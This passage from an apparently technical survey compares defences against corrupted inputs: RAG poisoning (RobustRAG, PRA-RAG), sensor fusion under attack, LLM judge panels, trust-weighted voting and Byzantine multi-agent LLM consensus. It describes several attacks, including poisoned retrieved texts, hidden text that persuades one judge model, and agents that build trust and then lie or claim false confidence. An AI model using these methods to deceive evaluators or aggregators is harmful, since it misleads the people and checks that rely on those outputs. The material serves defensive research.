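| Ordinary RAG | 69% | 0% | 5% | 16% |
| Keyword aggregation | 71% | 38% | 72% | 72% |
| Decoding aggregation | 62% | 37% | 57% | 56% |

Keyword aggregation did not lower accuracy on clean questions here, while decoding aggregation lowered it by seven points. Putting three passages in each group removed that loss but left only four groups, which lowered the proven accuracy.

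The large gap between the proven and measured results may mean that the proof is too pessimistic, or that the two attacks were too weak, since neither was designed to beat RobustRAG. An attacker who knew the defence could probably do better, but could not push accuracy on these questions below the proven figure with one passage. Proven accuracy was nearly twice as high for multiple-choice questions, at 71%, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from matching free-form answers.

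The loss was larger for longer texts. Another language model rated short biographies written by the same model at 78 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, between 63 and 71 with the versions of RobustRAG, and 59 without any documents. The more cautious versions therefore lost most of the benefit of retrieval.

### PRA-RAG and defences without a proof

RobustRAG has to call the model once for each group. To avoid these repeated calls, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the documents before the model answers. It forms all 56 possible sets of three from eight retrieved texts and converts each set into an embedding. For each set, it finds the smallest angle that takes in more than half of the other sets, then picks the set for which this angle is smallest, much as Krum picks the report closest to its neighbours. It averages the embeddings of the three chosen texts, giving more weight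 to those most relevant to the question, and the model answers from the result.

The method relies on most of the sets being clean. With K retrieved texts, ε of them poisoned (here ε is a number of texts, not a share), and sets of size n, this requires

C(K − ε, n) > ½ C(K, n).

If one of the eight texts is poisoned, 35 of the 56 sets are still clean, which is a majority. If two are poisoned, only 20 sets are clean, so the guarantee covers only one poisoned text. Tan and colleagues describe their main tests as having a 20% poisoning rate, but they round 20% of eight down to one text, so the actual rate is 12.5%.

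The table compares several defences against PoisonedRAG, an attack that uses false texts written to be retrieved and to mislead the model. TrustRAG looks for suspicious patterns in the texts and checks them against the model's own knowledge, while RAGForensics has a language model judge the texts in several rounds. Neither comes with a proof. The results are for Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, a set of general questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require several documents.

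| Defence | Natural Questions: correct without attack | Correct under attack | Attack succeeds | HotpotQA: correct without attack | Correct under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| TrustRAG | 65% | 62% | 3% | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| RAGForensics | 41% | 41% | 7% | 45% | 46% | 10% |
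| PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |

PRA-RAG was the best at keeping the model from giving the attacker's chosen answer, but RobustRAG answered more questions correctly under attack. With another model, Vicuna-7B, RAGForensics answered the most questions correctly under attack. The attacker's success rate against PRA-RAG never exceeded 9% across four kinds of attack and six models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini.

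Tan and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for PRA-RAG than the one proved for RobustRAG. Their bound limits how far an attack can turn the combined embedding, but doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. On Natural Questions under PoisonedRAG, the average bound was about 70 degrees with Mistral-7B and 100 degrees with Vicuna-7B, which leaves room for a very different meaning. To conclude that the chosen set is clean, they also have to assume that sets containing a poisoned text lie far from most of the clean ones. This might not hold if a false text copied a true one and changed a single name. RobustRAG's proof also covers documents that contain instructions to the model, which PRA-RAG is not designed to stop.

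Larger sets give a smaller embedding bound, which Tan and colleagues treat as better security. But larger sets are also less likely to be clean, meaning free of poisoned texts. With 12 texts, most sets of three are clean if up to two texts are poisoned, but most sets of five are clean only if no more than one is. In another experiment, four of 20 texts were poisoned, so slightly less than half of the sets of three were clean. The attack still succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the method can work even when its guarantee doesn't apply.

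The reported running times differ a lot. Xiang and colleagues found that RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, because each call reads a single short passage. Tan and colleagues measured about 26 seconds per question for RobustRAG and 6 for PRA-RAG on their own equipment. PRA-RAG's time rose to more than a minute with 16 texts and 560 sets, but checking a random 200 of the sets cut it to about 12 seconds.

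### Where separation fails

A vote among groups that each see different documents can be unanimous and wrong. Suppose one document shows that a maintainer cancelled a signing key on Monday, and another shows that someone used the key to sign an update on Wednesday. Together they reveal a forgery, but neither looks suspicious alone. If the two documents are in different groups, all ten groups may answer "no problem". The bound proves that corrupting up to four documents would not change this answer, but it doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

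Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into parts and voting on each. The repository could take one vote on when the key was cancelled and another on when the update was signed, then compare the two dates. This works only if someone knows which parts to ask about and each vote has its own safe margin. When there was no attack, separation did not reduce RobustRAG's accuracy on HotpotQA, perhaps because one passage was often enough to guess the answer. But the attack succeeded against RobustRAG more than twice as often on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions.

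Voting can also miss a true warning that appears in only one document. If one security notice describes a password stealer and the other nine documents praise the package, the vote is 9–1 for "harmless". Jorgensen and colleagues' rule, which raises the alarm over any one bad segment, would catch the notice, but a saboteur could trigger it with one forged notice. The repository should vote if it expects most documents to be relevant to the question, and use a rule closer to MAX if it expects only one or two to show harm.

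Allowing groups to abstain helps a little. If the nine other documents don't discuss security, a careful model should abstain on them, and the notice wins 1–0. But a one-vote lead isn't safe against even a single corrupted document, because a forged notice would win the same way.

No method of combining the answers can help once the attacker has written most of the useful passages. RobustRAG's proven accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were malicious. The limit can be lower for a particular question, because passages that don't help answer it don't offset false ones. If only three of the ten are useful, three false ones are enough to match them. Xiang and colleagues consider one or two malicious passages realistic for web search, where an attacker would have to push several sites into the top results. That assumption seems less safe for a company wiki that any employee can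 edit. Grouping the passages by source would limit each source to one vote, but an attacker who can pose as many sources would still get many votes.

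## Checking sensor readings against each other and against a model

Voting uses only the answers, so it fails once an attacker supplies most of them. Physical sensors usually come with more information. Their makers can state how far an untampered reading may be from the true value, and physical laws link different readings to one another and limit how fast they can change. A speedometer and a position sensor measure different quantities, but if the speedometer shows 60 km/h for a minute while the position reading stays the same, at least one of them is wrong.

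### Intervals instead of single readings

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each sensor reading as an interval. A pressure gauge that reads 98 bar and is accurate to within 2 bar gives the interval 96 to 100 bar, which contains the true pressure if the gauge is correct. With n gauges, of which at most f are wrong, the true pressure must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. Marzullo's rule returns the range between the lowest and highest values that lie in at least n − f intervals.

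If four gauges measure the pressure in a tank and at most one is wrong, the rule is to find the pressures consistent with at least three of the readings.

| Gauge | First case (bar) | Second case (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 96–100 | 96–100 |
| B | 97–102 | 97–102 |
| C | 98–103 | 98–103 |
| D | 104–108 | 101–105 |
| Result | 98–100 | 98–102 |

In the first case, D's interval doesn't touch the result, so D must be wrong and the system can ignore it. In the second case, A's and D's intervals don't overlap, so one of them is wrong, but the readings don't show which. Gauges A, B and C together allow 98 to 100, and B, C and D together allow 101 to 102, so the result has to cover both ranges. It also includes the values between 100 and 101, which only two gauges allow, because Marzullo wanted the result to be a single interval like any other sensor's.

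The top of the result jumps from 100 to 102 as soon as D's interval touches B's. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, warns that such a jump could pass through the controls to the machinery. He generally prefers a version by Schmid and Schossmaier, whose range runs from the (f + 1)th highest lower end to the (f + 1)th lowest upper end. This version gives 98 to 102 in both cases. Small changes in the readings cause only small changes in its result, but the range is sometimes wider than necessary.

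If at most f gauges are wrong, Marzullo's result always contains the true pressure. Its width depends on how large f is:

| Wrong sensors the rule allows for | Width of the result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | No wider than some honest sensor's interval |
| At least a third, but fewer than half | No wider than some sensor's interval, which may be a false one |
| Half or more | No limit |

This is why tolerating one faulty sensor takes four sensors in total. Suppose there are only three gauges, and the two correct ones report 97–100 and 99–102 bar while the faulty one reports 90–110 bar. Every value from 97 to 102 lies in at least two of these intervals, so the result is 5 bar wide, although each correct interval is only 3 bar wide. If a fourth, correct gauge reports 98–101 bar, a value must lie in at least three intervals, and the result narrows to 98–101 bar.

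In the middle row of the table, the result still can't be wider than the combined width of two honest intervals. This is because, when fewer than half of the sensors are wrong, each end of the result lies in at least one honest interval, and every honest interval contains the true value.

### Acting on the worst value in the range

Marzullo gives the example of a relief valve that must open when the pressure exceeds a limit. The designer can have it open if any value in the range is above the limit, or only if all of them are. The first choice is safer, since opening the valve unnecessarily is better than an explosion. A catalyst that is dangerous to inject at low pressure should be injected only if the whole range is above the minimum.

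The rule "open the valve if any value in the range is too high" is a worst-case rule like MAX, but one corrupted gauge can't trigger it at will. If fewer than a third of the gauges are corrupted, the top of Marzullo's range exceeds the true pressure by at most the width of one uncorrupted gauge's interval, so an attacker can cause a false alarm only when the pressure is already near the limit. The range also still contains the true pressure, so he can't cause a missed alarm.

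These guarantees require honest sensors to stay within their stated error. A manufacturer can test a gauge to measure its error, but nobody can promise that a scanner's harm score for disguised code is accurate to within 0.1. The sensors also have to fail independently, and aircraft sensors have sometimes failed together.

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) describes a method for sensors whose error limits are unknown. Suppose there are n sensors, of which at most f are corrupted. To find the group of n − f sensors that agrees most closely, the method measures how far the members of each such group lie from their average. If fewer than half of the sensors are corrupted, every group includes at least one honest sensor, so a group that agrees closely can't be far from the truth.

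An attacker who knows Marzullo's rule will keep his interval touching the result so that the system doesn't discard it. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee (2016), in *Attack-resilient sensor fusion for safety-critical cyber-physical systems*, study this attacker in vehicles whose sensors take turns broadcasting on a shared cable. A corrupted sensor that transmits last has already seen all the honest intervals and can place its own where it widens the result most. Taking over the least precise sensors doesn't widen the worst-case result, but taking over the most precise ones can produce the widest result possible. They therefore recommend protecting the precise sensors first and having them transmit first, so that a corrupted one sees little of what the others report before it transmits.

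Ivanov and colleagues also use earlier readings to narrow the range. If a robot was moving at 9 to 10 km/h and its speed can change by at most 1 km/h before the next reading, it must now be moving at 8 to 11 km/h, whatever the new readings are. Adding this history never widens the range. They tried both measures in simulation and on the LandShark, an unmanned ground vehicle, and report that both helped.

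### Recovering the true state from readings over time

A more detailed model lets a system compare sensors that measure different things. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe a system by its state x, a list of quantities such as position and speed, which changes according to

x(t + 1) = Ax(t), with readings y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

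The matrix A gives the next state, and C gives what uncorrupted sensors would read. The attacker's changes to the readings, e(t), can take any value for corrupted sensors and are zero for the rest. The same f sensors stay corrupted throughout, which is realistic if breaking into a sensor takes longer than collecting a few readings.

Suppose a car moves along a straight road at a constant but unknown speed. It has two position sensors and a speedometer, and at most one of the three is corrupted. Each position sensor also provides a measurement of speed, because speed can be calculated from the change in position over time. If both position sensors show the car advancing by 20 metres every second while the speedometer shows 15 metres per second, the speedometer must be wrong. But if the speedometer shows 20 metres per second, and one position sensor gives 0, 20 and 40 metres at one-second intervals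 while the other gives 50, 70 and 90, all three sensors agree about the speed and the readings can't establish which position sensor is right.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that a system can always recover the true state despite f corrupted sensors only if the remaining sensors would still determine the state after any 2f were removed. The car fails this test for f = 1, because removing its two position sensors leaves only a speedometer, and speed readings alone can't determine where the car is, no matter how many speedometers it has. A third position sensor would solve the problem.

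The factor of two comes from not knowing which sensors are corrupted. Suppose that two different states, a and b, would give the same readings on all but 2f sensors. Divide those 2f sensors into two halves:

- If the true state is a, an attacker who controls the first half can make it report what it would report in state b.
- If the true state is b, an attacker who controls the second half can make it report what it would report in state a.

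In both cases, readings from the first half match state b, readings from the second half match state a, and readings from the other sensors match both. Because the readings are identical in the two cases, no method can tell which state is true.

The number of corrupted sensors that a system can withstand is therefore always less than half of the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach this limit if the numbers in A and C are chosen at random. Engineered systems may not reach it, because their numbers aren't random. For example, a speedometer's reading doesn't depend on position, so its entry for position in C is exactly zero, which a random choice would almost never produce. Collecting readings for longer stops helping once the number of time steps equals the number of quantities in the state.

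The best method is to find the smallest set of corrupted sensors that could explain all the readings, but doing so is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster version that minimises the total size of the disagreements between the readings and the model, instead of the number of sensors that disagree. When every sensor measures the same single quantity directly, the resulting estimate is the median of the readings.

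The faster version can fail when some sensors respond more strongly to the state than others. Suppose two sensors measure x and a third measures 5x. The true x is 0, but the corrupted third sensor reports 5. With x = 0, one sensor is off by 5, while with x = 1, two sensors are off by 1 each. The faster version picks x = 1 because the total disagreement is smaller, while the exact method picks x = 0 because only one sensor disagrees. Dividing the third sensor's readings by 5 would fix this simple case.

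### False readings that fit the model

Power grid operators estimate the flow of electricity from many meters and check whether the readings fit a physical model of the grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter described false data injection, an attack on this check in which the attacker changes several readings together so that they still fit the model.

For example, suppose a substation receives 100 megawatts through one line and sends out 60 and 40 through two others, with negligible losses. If an attacker changes the 60 reading to 80, the readings no longer balance, which shows that a meter is wrong but not which one. If he also changes the 100 reading to 120, the readings balance again and the check doesn't detect the tampering.

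In the notation above, the attacker chooses a false change z in the state and adds e = Cz to the readings. The collector then receives

y = Cx + Cz = C(x + z),

which is exactly what honest sensors would report if the true state were x + z. A stricter check wouldn't help, because there is no mismatch to find.

To do this, the attacker has to control every meter whose reading z would change. At the substation, any false state changes at least two readings, so one corrupted meter always causes a mismatch, but two can go undetected. In general, f corrupted sensors can't go undetected if every false state changes more than f readings, and the operator can undo their changes if it changes more than 2f. Extra meters help only if the false state would change their readings too.

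López-Valcarce and Romero (2017) show that false data can push a surveillance network's probability of detection arbitrarily close to zero, and they propose detectors that rely on a few secured sensors. The operator has to choose those sensors carefully. If only the substation's incoming meter is secure, the attacker can still change the outgoing readings from 60 and 40 to 80 and 20 without changing their total. If any two meters are secure, the operator can use the balance to calculate the correct reading for the third.

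Another defence is to disturb the system on purpose. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, add small changes to a vehicle's control commands. For each group of sensors that an attacker might control, they calculate the set of readings the attack could produce and the set that is possible according to sensors known to be secure. They then choose control changes that push the two sets apart. Once the sets no longer overlap, the readings are certain to expose the attack. They tested the method in simulations of a drone under stealthy attacks on its satellite positioning and its LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The method can handle several corrupted sensors at once, but it needs some that the attacker can't reach.

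### When the collector learns nothing

Many sensor networks save power and bandwidth by having each sensor send only a yes or a no. Without a physical model to check these answers against, enough sensors that send false answers can make the combined data useless.

Kailkhura and colleagues calculate how many that takes when the liars know only what their own sensors show. If a liar changes a no to a yes with probability r and a yes to a no with probability s, the collector is "blind" when the corrupted share is

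ε = 1/(r + s).

The fraction of sensors that must be compromised to make the reports useless is smallest, at one half, when compromised sensors reverse every answer. For example, suppose an honest sensor reports yes 90% of the time when there is a signal and 2% of the time when there isn't. If half the sensors reverse their answers, each report has a 50% chance of being a yes whether or not there is a signal. The collector can then do no better than ignore the reports and rely on how common the signal usually is. If compromised sensors reverse only 80% of their answers, 62.5% of the sensors must be compromised to make the reports useless.

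The limit of one half doesn't depend on how accurate the sensors are. A compromised sensor that must rely on its own measurement is wrong about the true state as often as an honest one, so it takes one compromised sensor to cancel out each honest sensor.

Liars who know the truth need fewer accomplices. Kailkhura and colleagues note that earlier work made this assumption, as Marano, Matta and Tong did in 2009. It is rarely realistic, but it gives a worst case. Let p₁ be the probability that an honest sensor says yes when there is a signal, and p₀ the probability that it says yes when there isn't. If every liar sends the opposite of the truth, a report is equally likely to be a yes in both situations when (1 − ε)p₁ = ε + (1 − ε)p₀, which gives

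ε = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 + p₁ − p₀).

For the accurate sensors above, this limit is 47%. For sensors that are right equally often in both situations, it equals the limit that Guo and Kong found for yes-or-no experts. That limit is much lower when the honest experts are often wrong, so poor sensors are especially vulnerable to attackers who have a better way of finding out the truth.

Reports with more than two levels make the collector much harder to blind, according to *Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (2013). That result assumes attackers who know neither the truth nor the cut-offs between levels. Guo and Kong's warning about richer reports concerned stronger attackers, who knew the truth.

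*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (2015) finds that when lying sensors are too few to make the combined reports useless to the collector, they sometimes do more damage by making their own reports as uninformative as possible than by reversing every answer. If the collector works out that a sensor always reverses its answers, it can reverse them back and use them like honest ones.

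### Robots that check where a message came from

A collector can get past the limit of one half if it has evidence about the senders that doesn't come from their reports. Cavorsi, Akgün and colleagues tested this in *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (2023), using robots that reported whether roads in a model town were congested. The test used a Sybil attack, in which one adversary poses as many independent sources. Earlier researchers had shown that such an attack can make services like Google Maps misjudge traffic.

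Radio messages from one transmitter have similar physical properties, even if they are labeled as coming from different robots. The collector used these properties to give each robot a trust signal of 1 or 0. Cavorsi and colleagues found that 83.5% of honest robots and 16.9% of malicious ones got a 1.

Their first method uses the radio signals to decide which robots to trust, then combines only those robots' reports. Suppose six of ten robots are malicious, so they would win a simple vote. If the collector trusts every robot with a 1, it will trust on average about 3.3 of the four honest robots and 1.0 of the six malicious ones. Malicious robots then make up about 23% of the trusted group, compared with 60% of all the robots. At this level of accuracy, they would have to make up about 83% of all the robots before they were half of the trusted group.

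Unlike the two-stage method, the second method doesn't need an upper limit on the share of malicious robots, because it uses the radio signals and the reports together. For each possible answer, "congested" or "clear", it finds the set of malicious robots and the rate of lying that would best explain the evidence. It then picks the answer with the better explanation, after allowing for how common congestion is. In simulations it made fewer errors than the two-stage method but took more computation.

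With more than half of the robots malicious, the two-stage method was wrong 30.5% of the time and the second method 29.0%. If congestion is as likely as not, that is clearly better than guessing, but an error rate of about 30% is too high for most safety decisions. Cavorsi and colleagues prove that the two-stage method's error falls at least exponentially as robots are added, provided the proportion of malicious robots stays the same and honest robots are much more likely than malicious ones to pass the trust check. If too many robots are malicious, the method rejects all the reports and relies only on how common the event is.

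The theory also assumes that malicious robots don't coordinate their false reports and that the designer knows how accurate the trust signal is. An attacker who gave each false robot its own transmitter in a different place could presumably make the signal much less accurate.

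## Panels of language models and weights based on trust

Cavorsi and colleagues' collector could learn something even when only a minority of the robots were honest, because radio signals gave it separate evidence about each sender. Developers who combine language models usually have no such evidence. Some use several models as judges, which each score the same answer for qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. Others use several models as agents, which work on the same problem, show one another their answers and revise them. The repository could do either, by combining harm scores from five models or by letting the models discuss an update before they vote.

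A language model can produce a false report in several ways. It may refuse to answer or answer in the wrong format, and the program that reads the answer may then record a zero. In the repository, zero means harmless, so this would help the thief even if he had done nothing to cause it. The model may also be biased, for example by rating nearly everything highly. An attacker may hide text in an update that persuades one model but not the others, or he may take over an agent and write its messages himself.

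### A geometric median of judges

The usual way to combine judges is to average their scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, use the geometric median instead, treating each judge's list of scores as a single point. Their algorithm finds it by repeated averaging:

1. Start with the mean of the judges' lists.
2. Give each judge a weight of 1 divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a tiny minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
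3. Take the weighted average of the lists as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops moving.

For example, suppose two judges score an answer (4, 3) and (3, 4) on two qualities, and the third judge's output is unreadable and is recorded as (0, 0). The mean is (2.33, 2.33). The first round of reweighting moves the estimate to (2.75, 2.75), and it eventually settles at (3.21, 3.21), much closer to the other two judges' scores. The calculation takes microseconds, while each judge needs seconds to read an answer.

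Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 openly available models with 4 to 675 billion parameters. They used three datasets:

- HelpSteer 2, in which people rated answers from 0 to 4 on five qualities.
- HelpSteer 3, in which people said which of two answers they preferred and how strongly.
- UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers on four qualities, so a judge does well by agreeing with GPT-4.

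On average, 0.6% of the judges' outputs were unusable on HelpSteer 2, 3.4% on HelpSteer 3 and almost none on UltraFeedback. The smallest model failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3. These failures don't require a robust average, because the program can detect an unreadable output and either ask again or leave that judge out.

To test less obvious failures, Acharya and colleagues took panels of three judges and replaced each judge's scores with false ones at rates of up to 50%. The benefit of the geometric median depended on the kind of false score:

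- **Zeros or reversed scores.** The mean and the geometric median had similar errors, within 0.3 points of each other for the panel they examined most closely.
- **Random extremes**, where each quality gets either the lowest or the highest score. With 30% of the scores false, a panel of small models had a root-mean-square error of 1.18 on HelpSteer 2 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. A single model with 675 billion parameters, corrupted at the same rate, had an error of 1.55.
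- **Huge values far off the scale.** With 40% false on HelpSteer 2, the error was about 4,951 with the mean and 9.2 with the geometric median.

The error of 9.2 in the last comparison is larger than any answer on a scale of 0 to 4 could produce. A program that rejected scores outside the scale would do better than either rule. The paper's proof that the mean can have unlimited bias also assumes that scores have no limits.

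A panel of three can tolerate only one false judge. If each judge is false with probability r, independently of the others, at least two are false with probability 3r²(1 − r) + r³. This is 3% when r is 10%, 22% when r is 30% and 50% when r is 50%. Larger panels would help if the judges failed independently, but in the experiments a fourth judge added little, partly because the models tended to make similar errors.

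With no false scores, the geometric median's error was typically about 1% higher than the mean's, and at most 6.4% higher. The mean also did slightly better when Acharya and colleagues replaced some scores with the true ones plus modest random noise. The geometric median therefore seems to protect against biased scores while adding little error when scores are unbiased, but the evidence comes from failures that the researchers created. They say that a large test on naturally occurring failures is still needed.

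### When averaging is enough

In federated inference, several organisations combine their models without sharing them. Each organisation sends only its model's answers to a server, and each answer is a list of probabilities, one for each possible class, that add up to 1. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) allows fewer than half of the n models to send any list at all, and these models can be different for each question.

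The server needs only the class with the highest probability. If the honest models give "cat" an average of 0.50 and "dog" 0.49, an error of 0.01 in each can reverse the answer, so a robust average can be very accurate and still rank the wrong class first. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.05, the same error doesn't change the answer. The result also depends on how much the honest models disagree, because when they do, trimming discards honest values that would have affected the average.

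Dhasade and colleagues combine the two conditions. Let m be the gap between the two highest average probabilities, and let σ be the standard deviation of the models' probabilities for the class on which they disagree most, both measured before any corruption. A trimmed mean is certain to choose the same class as the uncorrupted average if

m ≥ 2[√(κn/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − f))]σ,

where κ = [6f/(n − 2f)] × [1 + f/(n − 2f)].

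With 17 models, four of them false, the gap between the top two classes must be at least 5.6σ. If those classes average 0.6 and 0.2, σ can be at most 0.07, so the models must agree closely. Even then, the guarantee is only that the panel picks the same class as the uncorrupted average would, and that class may itself be wrong.

The main experiments used 17 models, each trained on a different mix of data, and four of them sent false answers. CIFAR-100 is a collection of photographs like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and AG-News is a collection of news articles in four classes. The table shows accuracy under the most damaging of six attacks.

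| Rule | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24.6% | 39.3% | 54.9% |
| Median for each class | 27.8% | 41.7% | 53.2% |
| Geometric median | 25.4% | 39.0% | 52.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.2% | 44.9% | 55.3% |
| Learned rule (DeepSet-TM) | 48.2% | 49.6% | 77.5% |

The standard robust rules gained little over the mean, because no model can report a probability above 1 and the strongest attacker chose plausible lies. In one of the milder attacks, the false models reversed their scores, and the mean beat the median by 6 to 13 points.

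The learned rule did much better. It passes each model's list through the same small neural network, takes a trimmed mean of the results, and passes that mean through a second network that chooses the class. During training, Dhasade and colleagues repeatedly picked up to four models at random and altered their lists to mislead the rule, so that it learned to resist such changes. The rule lost a little accuracy when nobody was attacking. It also needed correctly labelled examples on the server, so the researchers set aside a tenth of the training data.

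### Weights from past accuracy

A server with trusted examples can also use them to measure each source's reliability and give better sources more weight. Without such examples, it could base the weights on each source's record or stated confidence. If the sources' accuracies are known and they make mistakes independently, a short calculation gives the best weights.

Suppose each voter answers yes or no, voter i is right with probability pᵢ, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. A yes from voter i is then pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no. For a no vote, the ratio is (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ. Since the mistakes are independent, the ratios multiply:

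odds of yes = Π (yes voters) pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) × Π (no voters) (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each yes vote adds

wᵢ = ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)]

and each no vote subtracts it. The answer is more likely to be yes if the total is above zero. Choosing the more likely answer every time makes the fewest mistakes, so no other rule does better under these assumptions.

A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time has 0.85. One 90% voter therefore outweighs two 70% voters but not three. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because the opposite of their answer is useful.

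If harm is rare, the repository should also correct the total. When one update in 100 is harmful, it should add ln(1/99), or −4.6. Harm is then still slightly less likely than not, even if two 90% scanners both warn of it. But if passing a harmful update is a hundred times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the repository should add 4.6 back before it decides.

### Gaining trust and lying once

In practice, a server has to estimate accuracy from past answers, and an attacker can answer correctly until it would benefit from lying. A common estimate after k right answers and no wrong ones is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which gives a weight of ln(k + 1). If four honest scanners are each known to be right 70% of the time, their combined weight is 3.39. A new scanner has a weight of 3.40 after only 29 right answers, so it can overrule all four. If the honest scanners were right 90% of the time, the new scanner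 would need 6,561 right answers to overrule them.

An attacker can easily build a good record in the repository, because most updates are harmless and a scanner that always answers "harmless" is usually right. One lie is not enough to lose the weight this record earns. With 29 right answers and one wrong one, the attacker's weight is still 2.71, more than that of three honest scanners together.

The bound for simple votes extends to weighted ones. A lie moves a voter's weight from one side to the other, so the decision is safe against f false voters if the winning side leads by more than twice the sum of the f largest weights. In this panel, the new scanner's weight is so large that even a unanimous decision fails the test for f = 1. Capping every weight at 0.85 would make a unanimous decision safe against two false voters, but it would also limit the influence of a scanner that really was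 better.

Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, tested weights that change with behaviour. They work at DGrid AI and simulated a network in which anyone can offer a language model or act as an evaluator. Evaluators score each output from 0 to 10, and the combined score determines what the model's operator earns. After each job, an evaluator's weight changes to

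new weight = old weight × [1 + λ(0.5 − d)],

where λ sets the speed of learning and d is the evaluator's distance from the combined score, divided by 10. The weight must also stay between a minimum and a maximum.

The five evaluators were small models that compared outputs with reference answers. Tian and colleagues used 2,000 outputs from five language models, half of them answers to questions and half news summaries. Before any attack, the mean of the evaluators' scores correlated at 0.581 with true quality, compared with 0.748 for the median and 0.725 for the trimmed mean. The median did better than the mean mainly because one evaluator tended to score good outputs lower than bad ones. The median almost matched the best single evaluator (0.754) without anyone having to know which one that was. But the measure of true quality was crude, because it counted only the words that an output shared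 with the reference answer.

In the attacks, false evaluators raised every score, lowered every score, added random noise, or were usually honest but occasionally reported a large error. The table shows how much the operators' average earnings changed when four of the five evaluators were false. An ideal defence would keep every figure at zero.

| Attack | Mean | Median | Adaptive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
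| Random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Occasional large errors | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowering every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raising every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

The adaptive weights performed almost exactly like the plain mean. The median did worse than the mean when the attackers all pushed in one direction. Theory predicts this, because at least two of the three evaluators on each job were false.

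The update rule explains why the weights had so little effect. It raises the weight of any evaluator whose score is within five points of the combined score on a ten-point scale. In the test without attackers, even the worst evaluator was only about two points away on average, so nearly every weight could rise to the maximum. An attacker could report scores four points away from the combined score on every job and still gain weight. If the weights change slowly, an attacker could lie by ten points on 40% of jobs and be one point away on the rest without losing weight over time. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the weights saturate, and suggest including occasional tasks with more reliable answers so that trust doesn't depend only on agreement with the group.

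### Six faulty agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that seven agents, weighted by confidence, can decide reliably even when six of them (85.7%) are faulty. A majority vote among seven can withstand only three false votes, and agreement protocols such as PBFT only two corrupted participants.

But the faulty agents in these experiments were weaker language models answering as well as they could, not attackers. In one version, the good agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six faulty ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. In the other, the good agent was Llama 3.1 8B and the faulty ones were Llama 3 8B. The tasks were ten school mathematics problems and ten prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Zheng and colleagues chose questions that the stronger models usually got right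 and the weaker ones often got wrong.

In CP-WBFT, each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. Finally, the system chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, so one confident agent can overrule six hesitant ones. The system uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

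Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. The simpler way was to prompt the model for a confidence score. They also trained a probe on the model's activations, using answers they had labelled as right or wrong, to predict whether an answer was right. The probe's predictions were correct 84% to 95% of the time on test data.

With the probe, the system chose the right answer to all ten questions in both tasks, for every arrangement of connections between agents. With stated confidence, it was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics problems but only 20% to 40% of the safety prompts. Before they exchanged answers, the agents in the mathematics test were already right 59% to 70% of the time on average. The "faulty" agents were therefore often correct, which makes the mathematics result less surprising.

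The probe gets past the limit of one half because labelled examples and the models' activations provide evidence beyond the answers, as the radio signals did for the robots' collector. It is useful if one organisation runs all the models and wants to know which answer to trust. It offers less protection if outsiders run the agents, since they could send false activations. The tests were also very small, and ten right answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%.

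### Confidence computed by the receiver

A compromised agent can claim a confidence of 1.0 for a false answer. If all agents are connected to one another, CP-WBFT's rule will then make every agent that is less than certain adopt that answer. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* and proposed an alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, in which agents ignore one another's claims of confidence.

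Each agent first answers the question and uses its model to score that answer between 0 and 1. It then receives its neighbours' answers and scores them the same way. It discards up to F of the worst answers that score below its own, where F is the number of faulty neighbours the system is built to withstand. It then gives its model the remaining answers and their scores, and prompts it to revise or keep its own answer. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, T. With n agents, the method needs n(1 + 2T) calls to a model, so seven agents need 49 calls for three rounds.

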